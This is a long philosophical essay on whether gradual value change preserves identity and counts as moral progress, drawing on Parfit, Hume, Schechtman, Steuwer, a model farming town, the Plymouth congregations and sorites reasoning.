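# Gradual value change and moral progress: when successors continue those who came before them

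## Value change, successors and the argument from small steps

People change what they care about over a lifetime, and cultures do so over centuries. Most of these changes are small, but they can add up until the last people in a line share almost no convictions with the first. Philosophers ask whether the last people carry on from the first or have only taken their place, a question that work on personal identity and on traditions bears on. They also ask whether the change was for the better, which is the subject of work on moral progress.

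An imaginary farming town is founded by religious settlers who hold ten convictions, which they see as the town's purpose. Among these are that only church members may vote, that debtors should go to prison, that fathers should choose their daughters' husbands, that nobody should work or play on a Sunday, and that God called them to the place. Each later generation replaces one of the ten. The founders' children let other residents vote, since those residents pay the same taxes and stand the same watch. The grandchildren stop jailing debtors, because a man in a cell cannot earn what he owes. The great-grandchildren let daughters choose their own husbands, after the town has seen several miserable marriages. Every generation has a reason that seems good to it, and agrees with its parents on nine points out of ten. After ten generations, or about 250 years, none of the founders' convictions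 is left. If the founders could visit on a Sunday, they would find people dancing and would not recognize them as their heirs.

Some real congregations have changed about as much. The Massachusetts Historical Society's guide to the records of the First Parish Church in Plymouth traces the congregation to the English village of Scrooby in 1606. Its founders were separatists, Protestants who had left the Church of England, and they met in secret in a manor house to worship God as they thought right. Some of them later crossed the Atlantic as the Pilgrims. Their church was at first Congregationalist and is now Unitarian Universalist, part of a liberal denomination that does not require its members to accept a creed. According to the Pluralism Project's *Unitarian Universalism*, humanism is the most popular theological strand in that denomination today. The First Parish Church in Plymouth still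 presents itself as the Pilgrims' church, with continuous records that go back to Scrooby.

Plymouth changed less smoothly than the imaginary town. According to the heritage guide Our Christian Heritage, the members who held to the doctrine of the Trinity left in 1801 and founded the Church of the Pilgrimage, which put up a plaque in memory of the Pilgrims "and of their successors". So the Pilgrims have two successors in one town. The First Parish has the institution and the records, while the Church of the Pilgrimage kept a doctrine the founders would have thought indispensable.

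### Values and how they change

A value is something that a person or group cares about for its own sake and uses to judge actions and outcomes. In *Understanding value change*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2022) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word. Psychologists mostly treat values as a stable part of someone's personality, while many sociologists treat them as shared ideas of the good that people have to take into account whether or not they accept them. In the sociological sense, a group's values can differ from what its members privately think. Van de Poel borrows an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Surveys in several countries find low support for female genital cutting, yet the practice remains widespread because each person believes that the others approve of it and would punish a refusal. The imaginary town could keep its quiet Sundays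 in the same way, for years after everyone who sincerely believed in them had died.

Value change is any change in what a person or group values, whether or not the change is good. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, uses a similarly neutral definition that covers shifts both between generations and within one life. Van de Poel lists four forms of value change in groups: a new value can arise, people can come to understand an old value differently, a value can become more or less important relative to others, and more or fewer people can hold it. Not every theory allows all four. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that all human beings share ten basic values, so on his account a society only re-ranks these values and never acquires a new one.

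It also matters whether a group's values change because its members change their minds or because new members replace them. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. If he is right, a town's outlook can change completely although hardly anyone in it changes their mind, because young people with different values replace the old as they die. Van de Poel cites studies in which migration, education or a shock such as a financial crisis shifted adults' values, so Inglehart's claim looks too strong as a general rule. But some of the change in any long-lived group must come from new members, and in that respect a town differs from a person growing old.

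Knowing what changed in people's values and why does not settle whether the change was good. Van de Poel's main example is the contraceptive pill and the new sexual morality that many people credit to it. Two historians could agree on every fact about that change and still disagree about whether it was good. Van de Poel allows for four verdicts: progress, regress, a morally neutral change, and uncertainty, where people do not know enough about the right values to judge.

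Moral progress is a change in values, conduct or institutions that is an improvement by some moral standard. Theories of progress differ on what the standard is and whether one standard can apply to every age. The definition includes conduct as well as values because one can change without the other. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, many people in Western societies now think that animals' interests count and find factory farming hard to justify, but most people still eat what it produces.

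Value drift is value change that is not guided by reasons for thinking the new values better. For example, someone moves to a city where great wealth and great poverty sit side by side, is angry about it for a year, and after five years no longer notices. He got used to the poverty, and no argument persuaded him that it was acceptable. The term is also commonly used more loosely. Dakara, in an entry for the AI Alignment Forum, describes drift as change in the values of a person or an AI system, often in ways that nobody originally intended. That description is too broad here because it could include a man whose friend argues him out of a prejudice. He did not intend to lose the prejudice, but he had a reason to. Whether a change counts as drift depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are better, so a drifting society could end up with better values by luck.

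A successor is whoever later takes an earlier party's place, whether a later self, a generation, a culture or perhaps another kind of being. The term is neutral. A successor is a continuation if what mattered about the earlier party survives in it, and a replacement if not. A replacement with no right to the place is a usurper. These terms apply to individual lives as well as dynasties. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a person's survival to a nation's, quotes a passage of Proust in which a man who has changed is "usurping his name".

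### Being the same thing and being alike

"The same" has two meanings in English, and mixing them up often causes confusion. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes them using billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If he paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did yesterday, but it is still the same ball, which is numerical identity. People who say that someone is "no longer the same person" after an accident use both senses: he is still the same man, but his character has changed. Similarly, a bride may expect marriage to make her a different person without expecting to stop existing.

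The essay *Identity & identities* sets out the strict logic of numerical identity. Everything is identical with itself. If A is identical with B, then B is identical with A. If A is identical with B and B with C, then A is identical with C (transitivity). Whatever is true of A is true of anything identical with A. This last rule allows change, because if a ball was white on Monday and is painted red on Tuesday, both facts are true of the same ball.

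Likeness is a poor guide to numerical identity over time, as two of Parfit's examples show. A caterpillar and a butterfly look nothing alike but are stages of one animal. An artist who paints over a self-portrait until it shows his father ends with a picture quite like the old one, but he has destroyed one painting and made another. What counts as surviving depends on the kind of thing. A wooden ship can have every plank replaced over fifty years and remain the same ship. Plymouth's congregation is now in its fifth meetinghouse. In nearby Hingham, according to Old Ship Church's *A Very Brief History*, a congregation with Puritan roots in 1635 has also become Unitarian Universalist, and it still owns the meetinghouse it built in 1681. Comparing the age of their buildings would not settle which congregation is truer to its founders.

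The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* treats the question of identity over time as whether the earlier being and the later being are one or two. Continuation does not require them to be one. A daughter who takes over her mother's school and runs it in her mother's spirit is plainly a second person, and she may well be a continuation of the first. The same is true of churches. If the First Parish and the Church of the Pilgrimage in Plymouth were both numerically the same congregation as the Pilgrims', they would be the same congregation as each other, which they are not. At most one of them can be the Pilgrims' church in the strict sense, though it is logically possible for both to continue it.

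Identity can also persist without continuation. In *Discourse on metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz supposes that a man suddenly becomes king of China on condition that he forgets everything he has been. Leibniz thinks this would be the same, for practical purposes, as destroying the man and creating a king of China in his place, and that the man has no reason to want it. Yet Leibniz also held that no substance ever perishes, so on his own view the forgetful king has the same soul as the man. Pruss (2024) cautions against drawing a theory of what persons are from the passage. Leibniz's point was ethical and religious, that reward and punishment make sense only for someone who remembers and that an afterlife without memory would not be worth having. On that reading, the case still shows that the same being can persist and lose what made its persistence worth wanting.

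### Continuing and improving

Whether a successor continues us and whether the change is an improvement are separate questions. Each can be answered yes or no whatever the answer to the other, so there are four cases. The questions are easy to confuse because people who dislike what their heirs have become tend to disown them, and people who admire a reform like to think the founders were already heading towards it.

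| | Better by a moral standard | Worse by the same standard |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the earlier party | The reformed self: a merchant who used to cheat his customers stops, is ashamed of it, and pays back what he remembers taking | The corrupted self: an honest customs officer accepts a small gift, then larger ones, with the same family, memories and ambitions throughout |
| Replaces the earlier party | The better stranger: a cruel man loses every memory and trait in an accident, and someone gentle wakes up in his bed | The worse stranger: a gentle man loses every memory and trait in the same way, and someone cruel wakes up |

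Leibniz's king is close to the better stranger, although the king is only grander than the man he displaced and may be no kinder. Aristotle similarly remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to own the whole world if he first had to become someone else. He adds that God already possesses the good, but that does not make it ours. A gain has to reach me to be mine, and the same holds for groups. If a plague emptied the imaginary town and kinder people from elsewhere moved into the houses, there would be more justice there, but the founders would have made no progress.

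It is sometimes hard to say whether a person has become worse or been replaced by someone worse. Parfit's 1973 paper describes a young Russian socialist who tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she must think of him as having ceased to exist. By his account, the cynical landowner of later years is a different and worse person. A neighbour who has seen him every day for thirty years might say he is the same person, corrupted. The neighbour and the young socialist can agree that the change was for the worse and disagree only about whether the landowner is still the same man.

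Improvement can also strain the tie between founders and their heirs. Aristotle argues that a friendship cannot last when one friend far outstrips the other in virtue, because the two no longer enjoy or approve of the same things, though the better man should make some allowance for their past friendship. Founders and heirs are not quite friends, but the founders of a town that had improved a great deal could still hardly bear to live there, and their horror would be weak evidence that it had got worse.

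### The argument from small steps

The last generation in the town has an obvious defence against the charge that it took the founders' place. It can say that each generation carried on from its parents, without breaking with them, and fixed one thing. If there was no betrayal at any step, there was none overall, and the present town is what the founders' own project grew into. An old man who shares no opinion with the student he once was can make the same defence. The premises below are a reconstruction of this argument and don't come from any particular author.

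1. Each step in the series preserves most of what matters about the party that takes it.
2. What every step preserves, the whole series preserves.
3. What holds for a person in this respect holds for a culture.
4. The steps were taken in an acceptable way.
5. Each step was an improvement by a standard that applies to the whole series.

Therefore the last successors continue the first party, and their gains are the first party's own progress.

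Several phrases in the argument need explanation. "What matters" is left open on purpose because philosophers disagree about whether it consists in memory, character, commitments or something else. For a congregation, it might be doctrine, practice or an unbroken institution. According to premise 2, this kind of preservation passes down a chain from the first link to the last, as numerical identity does because it is transitive. An "acceptable way" of changing values would normally include argument and experience and exclude threats and deception. Premise 5 requires all ten of the town's steps to be judged by the same standard, so it is not enough that each generation preferred its own change by the values it had just adopted.

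The first two premises support the claim that an old man continues the student he was, and the third extends that claim to towns and churches. The fourth and fifth are included to justify the words "progress" and "own".

If premise 1 is false, at least one step was a replacement, even if all the others were gentle. If premise 2 is false, each generation may continue the one before it while the last replaces the first. If premise 3 is false, the argument may still vindicate the old man, but the town needs a separate defence. If premise 4 is false, the heirs may have better values as a result of something done to their line, so the founders can claim no credit for those values and may have a grievance. If premise 5 is false, the heirs may truly continue the founders without being any better than they were.

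## Psychological connectedness and continuity in one life

According to Premise 1 of the argument from small steps, each step preserves most of what matters about the party that takes it. This is easiest to examine in a single life. A man who changes his mind keeps his body and his name, and usually most of his memories. Whether he also keeps what matters about him depends on what his survival consists in, and Parfit begins his 1973 paper with two views on this question.

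### The Simple View and the Complex View

On the Simple View, any future person either is me or is someone else, and which is true is a further fact beyond all the facts about bodies and minds. Identity holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, there is no such further fact, and my identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuities, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit sets the bodily continuities aside as morally trivial.

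He thinks that many people who say they reject the Simple View still assume it without realizing. Suppose you learn that a future person will have a third of your memories and a few of your habits, and that he will be in pain. If you are sure that the pain must be either wholly yours or not yours at all, you are relying on the Simple View, because memories and habits can carry over to any degree and so can't explain why the answer must be all or nothing.

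Parfit compares personal identity with kinship. A sister and a remote cousin are equally my relatives in the sense that each of them is one, but the sister is a closer relative. In Parfit's terms, being a relative has degrees in its nature but not in its logic. On the Complex View, the same is true of being the same person, so the view does not require anyone to say that a person is sixty per cent himself.

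Parfit also compares persons with nations. A nation's survival just involves continuities, such as those of a people and a political system, and the Norman Conquest weakened these in England. A historian who knew exactly how the Conquest had affected them would have nothing further to discover about whether a nation ceased to exist in 1066. Parfit offers the comparison as a rough test of whether someone takes the Complex View, which accepts that a person's survival is a matter of degree, as a nation's is, or the Simple View, which rejects the comparison.

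In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit developed the Complex View into what he called Reductionism. According to Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, in the 1990s Parfit briefly turned to the view that persons are animals, but then returned to a more sophisticated version of his old position, which he was still defending in print in 2012.

### Connectedness and continuity

The definitions in *Reasons and Persons* start from direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait that lasts from one day to another also counts as a direct connection.

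Psychological connectedness is the holding of such connections. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are enough connections. He does not think anyone can define "enough" precisely, but he proposes that there are enough if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. Hypothetically, if nearly everyone had at least 4,000 connections from each day to the next, 2,000 would be enough.

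Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a particular week when she was ten and share none of the plans she had then, so she has few direct connections to the girl she was. She is still continuous with that girl if strong connectedness held from each day to the next throughout the years between.

Parfit needs both notions because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. He is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and was then strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on, but he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, even though he is the same person. Continuity is transitive, so unlike strong connectedness it can be a criterion of identity, as long as nobody else is also continuous with the earlier person.

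The connections must also have the right kind of cause. Parfit imagines that his companion shouts something just before he falls and loses consciousness in a climbing accident, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but this is not a memory, because the impression comes from what his companion told him. Memory in the ordinary sense needs its normal cause, but Parfit thinks any cause will do for survival. He compares this to an artificial eye that gives a blind man the same visual experiences as a natural one, which is just as good even if it is not strictly seeing.

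Parfit uses "Relation R" to mean psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. He regards connectedness as more important. If only continuity mattered, nobody should mind losing all their memories of their past life, but most people would mind very much. Most people also want their lives to have some unity, without continual swings in what they care about, although such swings need not break continuity. They also value parts of their character and want to keep them. Parfit would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. A man can give up all his ideals and still be continuous with himself, provided that enough of his memories, habits and beliefs carry over from one day to the next.

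### Division and what matters

Relation R and identity nearly always go together, so ordinary lives do not show which of them matters. Parfit separates them with an imaginary operation he calls My Division. He supposes that he is an identical triplet. If surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body, he would survive, with a body much like the old one. People have also survived strokes and injuries that put one hemisphere of the brain out of action. So he would survive if surgeons moved half of his brain and destroyed the rest. In My Division, an accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons move one half of his brain into each brother's body. Both patients wake up with his character and apparent memories of his life, and each believes that he is Parfit.

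It is hard to say what has happened to him. If he has not survived, the operation killed him because both halves of his brain were transplanted successfully, although he would have lived if only one had been. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. If he is one of the two patients, nothing makes him that one rather than the other, since they start out exactly alike. If he is both, by the logic of identity they are one person, even if they live at opposite ends of the earth, forget each other and one day play tennis as strangers. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither, but that this matters very little. His relation to each patient contains everything that ordinary survival contains, and the only thing wrong is that there are two of them.

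Parfit expresses this as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity and U is the fact that R holds uniquely, between one present person and only one future person. The value of his relation to one patient must depend mostly on the relation itself, which a second patient does not change. So R without U keeps most of its value, and identity matters mainly because it includes R. Parfit allows that uniqueness may make a small difference. Both patients would want to write the book he was planning, but it would be pointless for both to do so. On the other hand, one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, whereas a single life might not have had room for both.

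The operation will probably never be possible, because surgeons could not divide the lower brain without impairing it, but Parfit considers this a technical obstacle that does not affect the argument. A believer in the Simple View can instead answer as Roderick Chisholm did. Chisholm, whom Parfit quotes, insisted that each patient either would or would not be him, even if all the normal criteria for deciding broke down. David Lewis, as Suikkanen reports, held that the case involves two persons from the start, who share their stages before the operation. Lewis's proposal would let both persons survive, but it requires counting two people even before the operation.

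In My Division, R holds at full strength without identity. R can also weaken greatly as someone ages normally, even though he remains the same person. Parfit's best-known example of this concerns a promise.

### The nineteenth-century Russian

In Parfit's 1973 paper, a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse her consent even if he asks for it. He tells her that he will not outlive his ideals, so she should regard the husband who makes that request as only his later self ("his corrupted later self" in *Reasons and Persons*). She promises. In middle age, when his ideals have faded, he asks her to revoke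 the document and declares that he releases her from her promise.

Ordinarily the husband's later request would release his wife from her promise. Most people think that someone in sound mind can always waive a promise made to him, whatever its content. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to disregard that order and retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can't justify refusing her husband's request just because she promised to ignore it.

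People can usually release others from promises made to them, but there are familiar exceptions. A smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them, and Odysseus, tied to the mast, hears the Sirens and wants to go to them. The friend can refuse the smoker without thinking that he has become somebody else. She owes the refusal to him, and his begging does not release her because addiction clouds his judgement. Great pain or stress can have the same effect. Parfit stipulates that this explanation does not apply to the Russian. The Russian's wife does not think that her husband, who now wants something else, has lost the ability to make considered judgements.

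If the wife still thinks her promise binds her, she must believe that the man now asking her to break it is not, in some sense, the man to whom she made it. Parfit's notion of a later self, a stage of a life only weakly connected to an earlier stage, explains how. On this view, she made the promise to the young man she married, and only he could have released her. People sometimes have obligations like this to the dead. If someone promised a friend to help his children and the friend has since died, no one can release them from the promise. The wife's position is similar, except that she lives with the young man's later self. She may feel that she has obligations to two people and that doing what one asks would betray the other.

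Parfit agrees that people could abuse talk of later selves to escape their obligations. If he robbed a bank this morning and blamed his past self, others could more plausibly reply that it was him. No fixed criteria determine when a new self begins, just as none determine when medieval England ended, but a speaker can draw the line sincerely or insincerely. The wife did not choose to believe that the man she married has gone. She can agree that her husband is the same person but still think that this leaves out most of what has happened, as a historian might prefer to treat the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union separately.

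Dividing a life into selves also creates a problem for the young man. If his middle-aged self is like another person, then he is giving away an estate that somebody else will inherit, much as a father might sign away his son's legacy. Parfit notes that someone who promises on behalf of "all my later selves" may be able to bind only his present self. So thinking in terms of successive selves gives the wife a reason to keep her promise, but also a reason to doubt that the young man was entitled to ask for it.

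### Changing for the better

Connectedness is defined without regard to whether the younger or the older man is better, though it is easy to side with a generous young man against a cynical older one. A man who loses bad aims and traits loses as many connections as one who loses good ones.

Suppose the young man is the heir of a harsh landlord and intends to evict the tenants when he inherits. He worries that age will soften him, so he signs a document that commits the estate to the evictions and makes his wife promise never to release him from it. At fifty he is ashamed of the plan and asks her to release him. He has changed as much as Parfit's Russian, and there is as much reason to say that the young man no longer exists, yet hardly anyone would want his wife to refuse.

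This could mean that readers of the original story are moved by the socialist's cause rather than by any loss of connectedness. Another explanation is that a promise to help with a wrong has little force, whoever received it. The reformed landlord's wife could then break hers without deciding whether her husband is still the man she married. In experiments on moral character, psychologists have tested more directly whether people judge improvement and decline differently.

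How the Russian came to hold his new opinions may matter as much as whether they are better. In 2004 the philosopher Marya Schechtman retold his story with other reasons for the change, which Beck describes in *Going Narrative*. In one version, the Russian learns that his comrades are corrupt. In another, he finds that the peasants would use the wealth in a way that prolonged their own subjection, and in a third he comes to see his socialism as well meant but naive. He still gives up his commitment in these versions, but because other considerations outweigh his old values, not because he has stopped feeling their force. Schechtman thinks such a change might well pose no real threat to his survival. In Parfit's version, as she reads it, wealth corrupts him from outside and he no longer feels the force of his old values.

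Schechtman calls the link that remains in her versions empathic access, a sympathy with one's earlier outlook that goes beyond remembering it. She argued in *Empathic access* (2001) that psychological continuity theories and narrative theories of identity both overlook this link. She objects that Parfit lumps together continuity of consciousness, which is mainly a matter of memory, and continuity of personality. The older Russian remembers the promise but has lost the personality he had when he asked for it, so he survives if the test is continuity of consciousness but not if it is continuity of personality. On Schechtman's own account, a person survives to the extent that she can go on living her life, and how far a change prevents this depends on the details of that life.

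Beck replies that he cringes at what he did when he was sixteen. He has no sympathy with the values behind those actions, but he would not be embarrassed if he did not see the actions as his own. He also argues that the psychological view has always required causal links between earlier and later states, rather than mere likeness. Since plenty of these links join the older Russian to the younger, Beck concludes that the Russian survives and that Parfit should never have used the example. Beck's embarrassment is a good counterexample to the claim that survival requires sympathy. It does not refute the weaker claim that a man who gave up his ideals for reasons his younger self could have appreciated has kept more of that self than a man who merely grew fond of his money, even if the two hold the same opinions at fifty.

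### From personal identity to morality

Parfit makes only a modest claim for the case. He says that the Complex View supports certain moral claims by making them more plausible and helping to explain them, but he denies that it entails them. Most people think that children are not bound by their parents' commitments. Someone who accepts the Complex View may be inclined to say the same about later selves but does not have to, because two relations can be similar in form and still differ in moral importance.

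Parfit is just as cautious in *Reasons and Persons*. He considers the extreme claim that, if there is no further fact of identity, past commitments never bind anyone, and he judges both the claim and its denial defensible. He finds it plausible that weaker psychological connections make commitments weaker and reduce the punishment a person deserves. In his example, a ninety-year-old man who rightly holds the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks this man may not now deserve to be punished.

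Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, gives a Kantian reply to Parfit. She argues that even if no deep fact makes her identical to whoever will occupy her body in the future, she still has reasons to regard that person as the same rational agent, and that these reasons are practical rather than metaphysical. She first asks why anyone thinks of herself as one person even now. Her answer, as *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) explains it, is that to take any single action, someone has to regard herself as one self that responds to reasons, whether or not such a self can be found in the world. To carry out a plan of life, she must also think of herself as one person over time.

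The young Russian is an awkward case for this reply. He plans decades ahead, but he does not trust the man who will then occupy his body to carry out the plan, so he relies on a legal document and his wife. A Kantian could say that he is failing as an agent, because he treats his own future decisions as events to guard against instead of resolving to stand by his ideals. That criticism may be fair, but if the unity of a life comes from carrying out plans, a man who abandons the plan around which he organized his life has lost some of that unity, and his wife has noticed the loss.

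In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) grants that identity is not what matters for a person's concern about his own future, but denies that morality has to change as a result. He is arguing against Parfit's defence of utilitarianism. Critics say that utilitarians weigh one person's losses against another's gains as if both fell within a single life. Parfit answered that the boundary between lives matters less if each life is only loosely unified. Steuwer replies that lives are not loosely unified, because the more important part of Relation R is continuity, which either holds or does not and so cannot weaken over time.

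Steuwer's main example is Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a woman learns that she will develop the disease and that someone will then torture her. By then she will have lost many of her memories and plans, so connectedness will be low, although continuity holds until the late stages. If her concern for her future self depended on connectedness, the prospect of torture should frighten her less than it would if she expected to stay well. Steuwer thinks she should be just as horrified. He accepts that people badly want to keep their memories and character, but says their concern for the later person does not depend on keeping them. Similarly, parents want a child to be successful and happy, but their love does not end if the child is neither.

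Steuwer also argues that if connectedness came first, improving oneself would often be irrational. A young woman from a working-class family may expect university to change her deeply. On that view, she would have to discount its benefits, because they would go to someone less connected to her. David Shoemaker had objected to such arguments that a person's intention to improve itself connects her to her later self. In response, Steuwer describes someone who becomes a parent for unrelated reasons, foreseeing but not intending that it will make her more responsible. It is no less rational for her to go ahead.

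Steuwer's torture example is convincing about pain. The young Russian would presumably dread an agonizing illness at fifty whatever he expected to believe by then. But he wanted the peasants to have the land, and he asked his wife for loyalty to the man who meant to give it to them, not for protection from pain. Continuity secured neither the land transfer nor her loyalty. Concern for a later self's suffering and loyalty to an earlier self's ideals can rest on different relations, and the example bears only on the suffering.

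Premise 1 is therefore safer on some readings of "what matters" than on others. If it means whatever makes people fear their own future pain, almost any change of mind preserves it. If it includes ideals, a man can lose much of what matters while keeping his body and his memory, even if nobody deceived or threatened him. Counting connections would not show how much he had lost. The Russian gave up one set of convictions among thousands of beliefs and habits, but his politics, his plans for the estate and his wife's idea of him all depended on it. One of the farming town's ten convictions, that God called the founders to the place, may be similar. A generation that gave it up first would still share its parents' other nine, but might have lost the founders' reason for holding most of them.

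## Gradualness: what small steps preserve and what they lose

Premise 2 of the argument from small steps is that the whole series preserves whatever every step preserves. People easily assume this, and David Hume's work on identity suggests why. In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he notes that a change in any considerable part of a body destroys its identity, but that people are less inclined to think so when the change happens "gradually and insensibly".

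### Hume on gradual change

Hume thinks that, strictly speaking, a lump of matter that gains or loses even a tiny part is no longer the same lump. People call it the same because their thoughts pass so smoothly from the lump before the change to the lump after it that they seem to see one unchanging thing. How large a change seems depends on its proportion to the whole. A planet that lost a mountain would still pass for the same planet, while a change of a few inches could make a small body seem like a different one. Expected changes also seem smaller. People expect rivers to flow, so they call a river the same for centuries even though all its water changes within a day. Hume concludes that judgements of identity depend on how much a change interrupts the observer's train of thought.

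If Hume is right, a historian may easily follow the farming town from one generation to the next, but that is no evidence that anything of the founders survived. Hume adds that once people notice that the accumulated changes are large, they hesitate to call the thing the same, however slowly it changed. The founders' imaginary Sunday visit would be such a moment.

Hume also describes a causal connection that runs through a whole series of changes. He compares the soul to a republic, which remains the same republic while its members give rise to new ones and its laws and even its constitution change. A person can likewise change his character without losing his identity, because his earlier thoughts and feelings cause his later ones. This causal chain extends further than memory. Hume points out that hardly anyone can say what he was thinking on a date such as the first of January 1715, but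 nobody concludes that he was a different person then. Hume later found an inconsistency in his account of personal identity. The dissertation *Personal Identity in Hume's Enlightenment Science of Man* (1980) tentatively recommends the republic as the best starting point for a Humean account that avoids the difficulties of the original.

Causal descent does pass down a chain from the first link to the last, so premise 2 is true of it. But it is a weak kind of preservation. A drunkard's son may become a strict teetotaller because of what he saw at home. The father caused the son's convictions, but the son does not continue the father in that respect.

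### The ten convictions

The farming town can serve as a simple numerical model, with the founders as generation 1. Each later generation replaces one of the founders' ten convictions and keeps everything else, so the number of convictions any two generations share is ten minus the number of steps between them.

| Generations compared | Steps between them | Convictions shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 9 |
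| 1 and 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 and 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 11 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose that a later generation continues an earlier one if it shares at least half of its convictions. Generation 6 then continues generation 1, and generation 11 continues generation 6, but generation 11 does not continue generation 1, so the relation is not transitive. Each generation shares nine-tenths of its convictions with the one before it, yet the last shares none with the founders.

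Premise 2 sounds like a truism because, on one reading, it is one. If every step preserves the same thing, the whole series preserves it. If all ten generations had kept the belief that God called the founders to the place, the last would still hold it. But premise 1 guarantees only that each step preserves most of what matters, and what is preserved may differ from step to step. In the model, each step preserves nine convictions, but no single conviction lasts through the whole series.

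Agreement between adjacent generations does not determine how much the first and last will share. If every generation revised only the same one of its ten convictions, say the one about Sundays, generations 1 and 11 would share the other nine, just as adjacent generations do. If each generation instead replaced one conviction at random, it would sometimes replace one that was already new, so on average about three and a half of the founders' ten would survive ten steps (10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5).

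In Parfit's terms, premise 2 holds for continuity but fails for connectedness, which needs direct links. A defender of the town could say that only continuity matters, but would then have to accept that the last generation continues the founders whatever it believes, as long as the town's beliefs changed slowly enough.

### The Combined Spectrum

The model's line is at exactly half, but real judgements about survival have no exact line. Parfit explores this with a range of imaginary operations he calls the Combined Spectrum. In the first case, surgeons do nothing, and he wakes up as usual. In the second, they replace a few of his cells, and the person who wakes up lacks some of his memories, has a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life, and enjoys acting, which Parfit does not. In later cases, the patient has more of Garbo's cells and character and less of Parfit's. In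 the last case, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo, as she was at thirty, out of new matter.

Parfit survives the first operation and clearly does not survive the last. If the question of whether the patient is Parfit must always have an answer, then somewhere in the range a few cells and one small psychological change make the difference between life and death. Nobody could find out where, because patients' beliefs about who they are prove nothing in such cases. A separately existing soul might explain a sharp line, but Parfit thinks the evidence is against souls of that kind. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Will it be me?" is empty. Someone who knows which cells and which memories will remain knows everything there is to know. People could agree on a line for tidiness, but it would be irrational to think that the case just before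 it is as good as survival and the case just after it is as bad as death.

Parfit compares these cases to heaps of sand, the standard example of the sorites paradox. According to Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018), the paradox starts from the obvious truth that a million grains can make a heap, adds that "heap" has no sharp boundary, and ends with the absurd conclusion that one grain is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* says that neighbouring items in a sorites series must differ so little that a word that applies to one seems bound to apply to the other. Philosophers call this tolerance. The word must also be true of the first item and false of the last.

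An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that sorites arguments come in pairs, one that adds grains and one that removes them. The town's argument can also be reversed, starting from the claim that generation 11 has replaced the founders. Putting back one of the founders' convictions surely can't turn a replacement into a continuation, so generation 10 had replaced them too. Nine more steps lead to the conclusion that the founders replaced themselves. The town's defenders will reject the starting claim, but they need a reason other than the smallness of the steps, because the steps are just as small in both directions.

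Three of the best-known theories of vagueness give different accounts of the middle generations. On the epistemic theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so one generation in the town was the first to replace the founders rather than continue them, but nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways to draw the line, and that a vague statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Generation 2 continues the founders on all of them and generation 11 on none. Generation 6 continues the founders on some but not others, so the statement that it continues them is neither true nor false. On a degree theory, that statement might be half true. The claim that one more change makes no difference is then nearly true at each step, but the small shortfalls from full truth add up to a large one over ten steps.

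On each of these theories, the principle that one small change never makes a difference is not wholly true, so we can't use it to reason step by step from the town's founders to their heirs. Graff (1997) warns in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* that giving up such a principle does not by itself solve the paradox, because we must still explain why it seemed so plausible. Hume's smooth passage of thought is one possible explanation. Premise 2 also fails for a reason other than vagueness, since "shares at least half" is precise but can hold at every step of the chain without holding between the first and last members.

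The Combined Spectrum also differs from the town because it is a set of alternative operations, and a patient has only one of them. Parfit allows that a body, like a ship repaired plank by plank, could have all its matter replaced and still exist, if the change were gradual. So suppose surgeons turned Parfit into Garbo over fifty years, a few cells a week, while he lived an ordinary life between operations. The final patient would be linked to him by an unbroken physical and psychological chain, but would remember nothing about him. If continuity were enough for survival, he would survive the slow procedure but not the quick one, although both would produce the same sort of woman, with the same memories and concerns. It is hard to see why he should care which procedure he had, apart from the extra years the slow one would give him before the change was complete.

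### Approval of each step

The town's defenders can also point out that every generation approved of the change it made. But people can approve of each step and still reject the total change, just as each stage can resemble the one before it while the last looks nothing like the first. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Above "off" it has a thousand settings, each so close to the next that he cannot feel the difference. Each week he may try all the settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up, but he may never move down again. Every week it seems sensible to take the money. At the top he has ten million dollars and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to "off".

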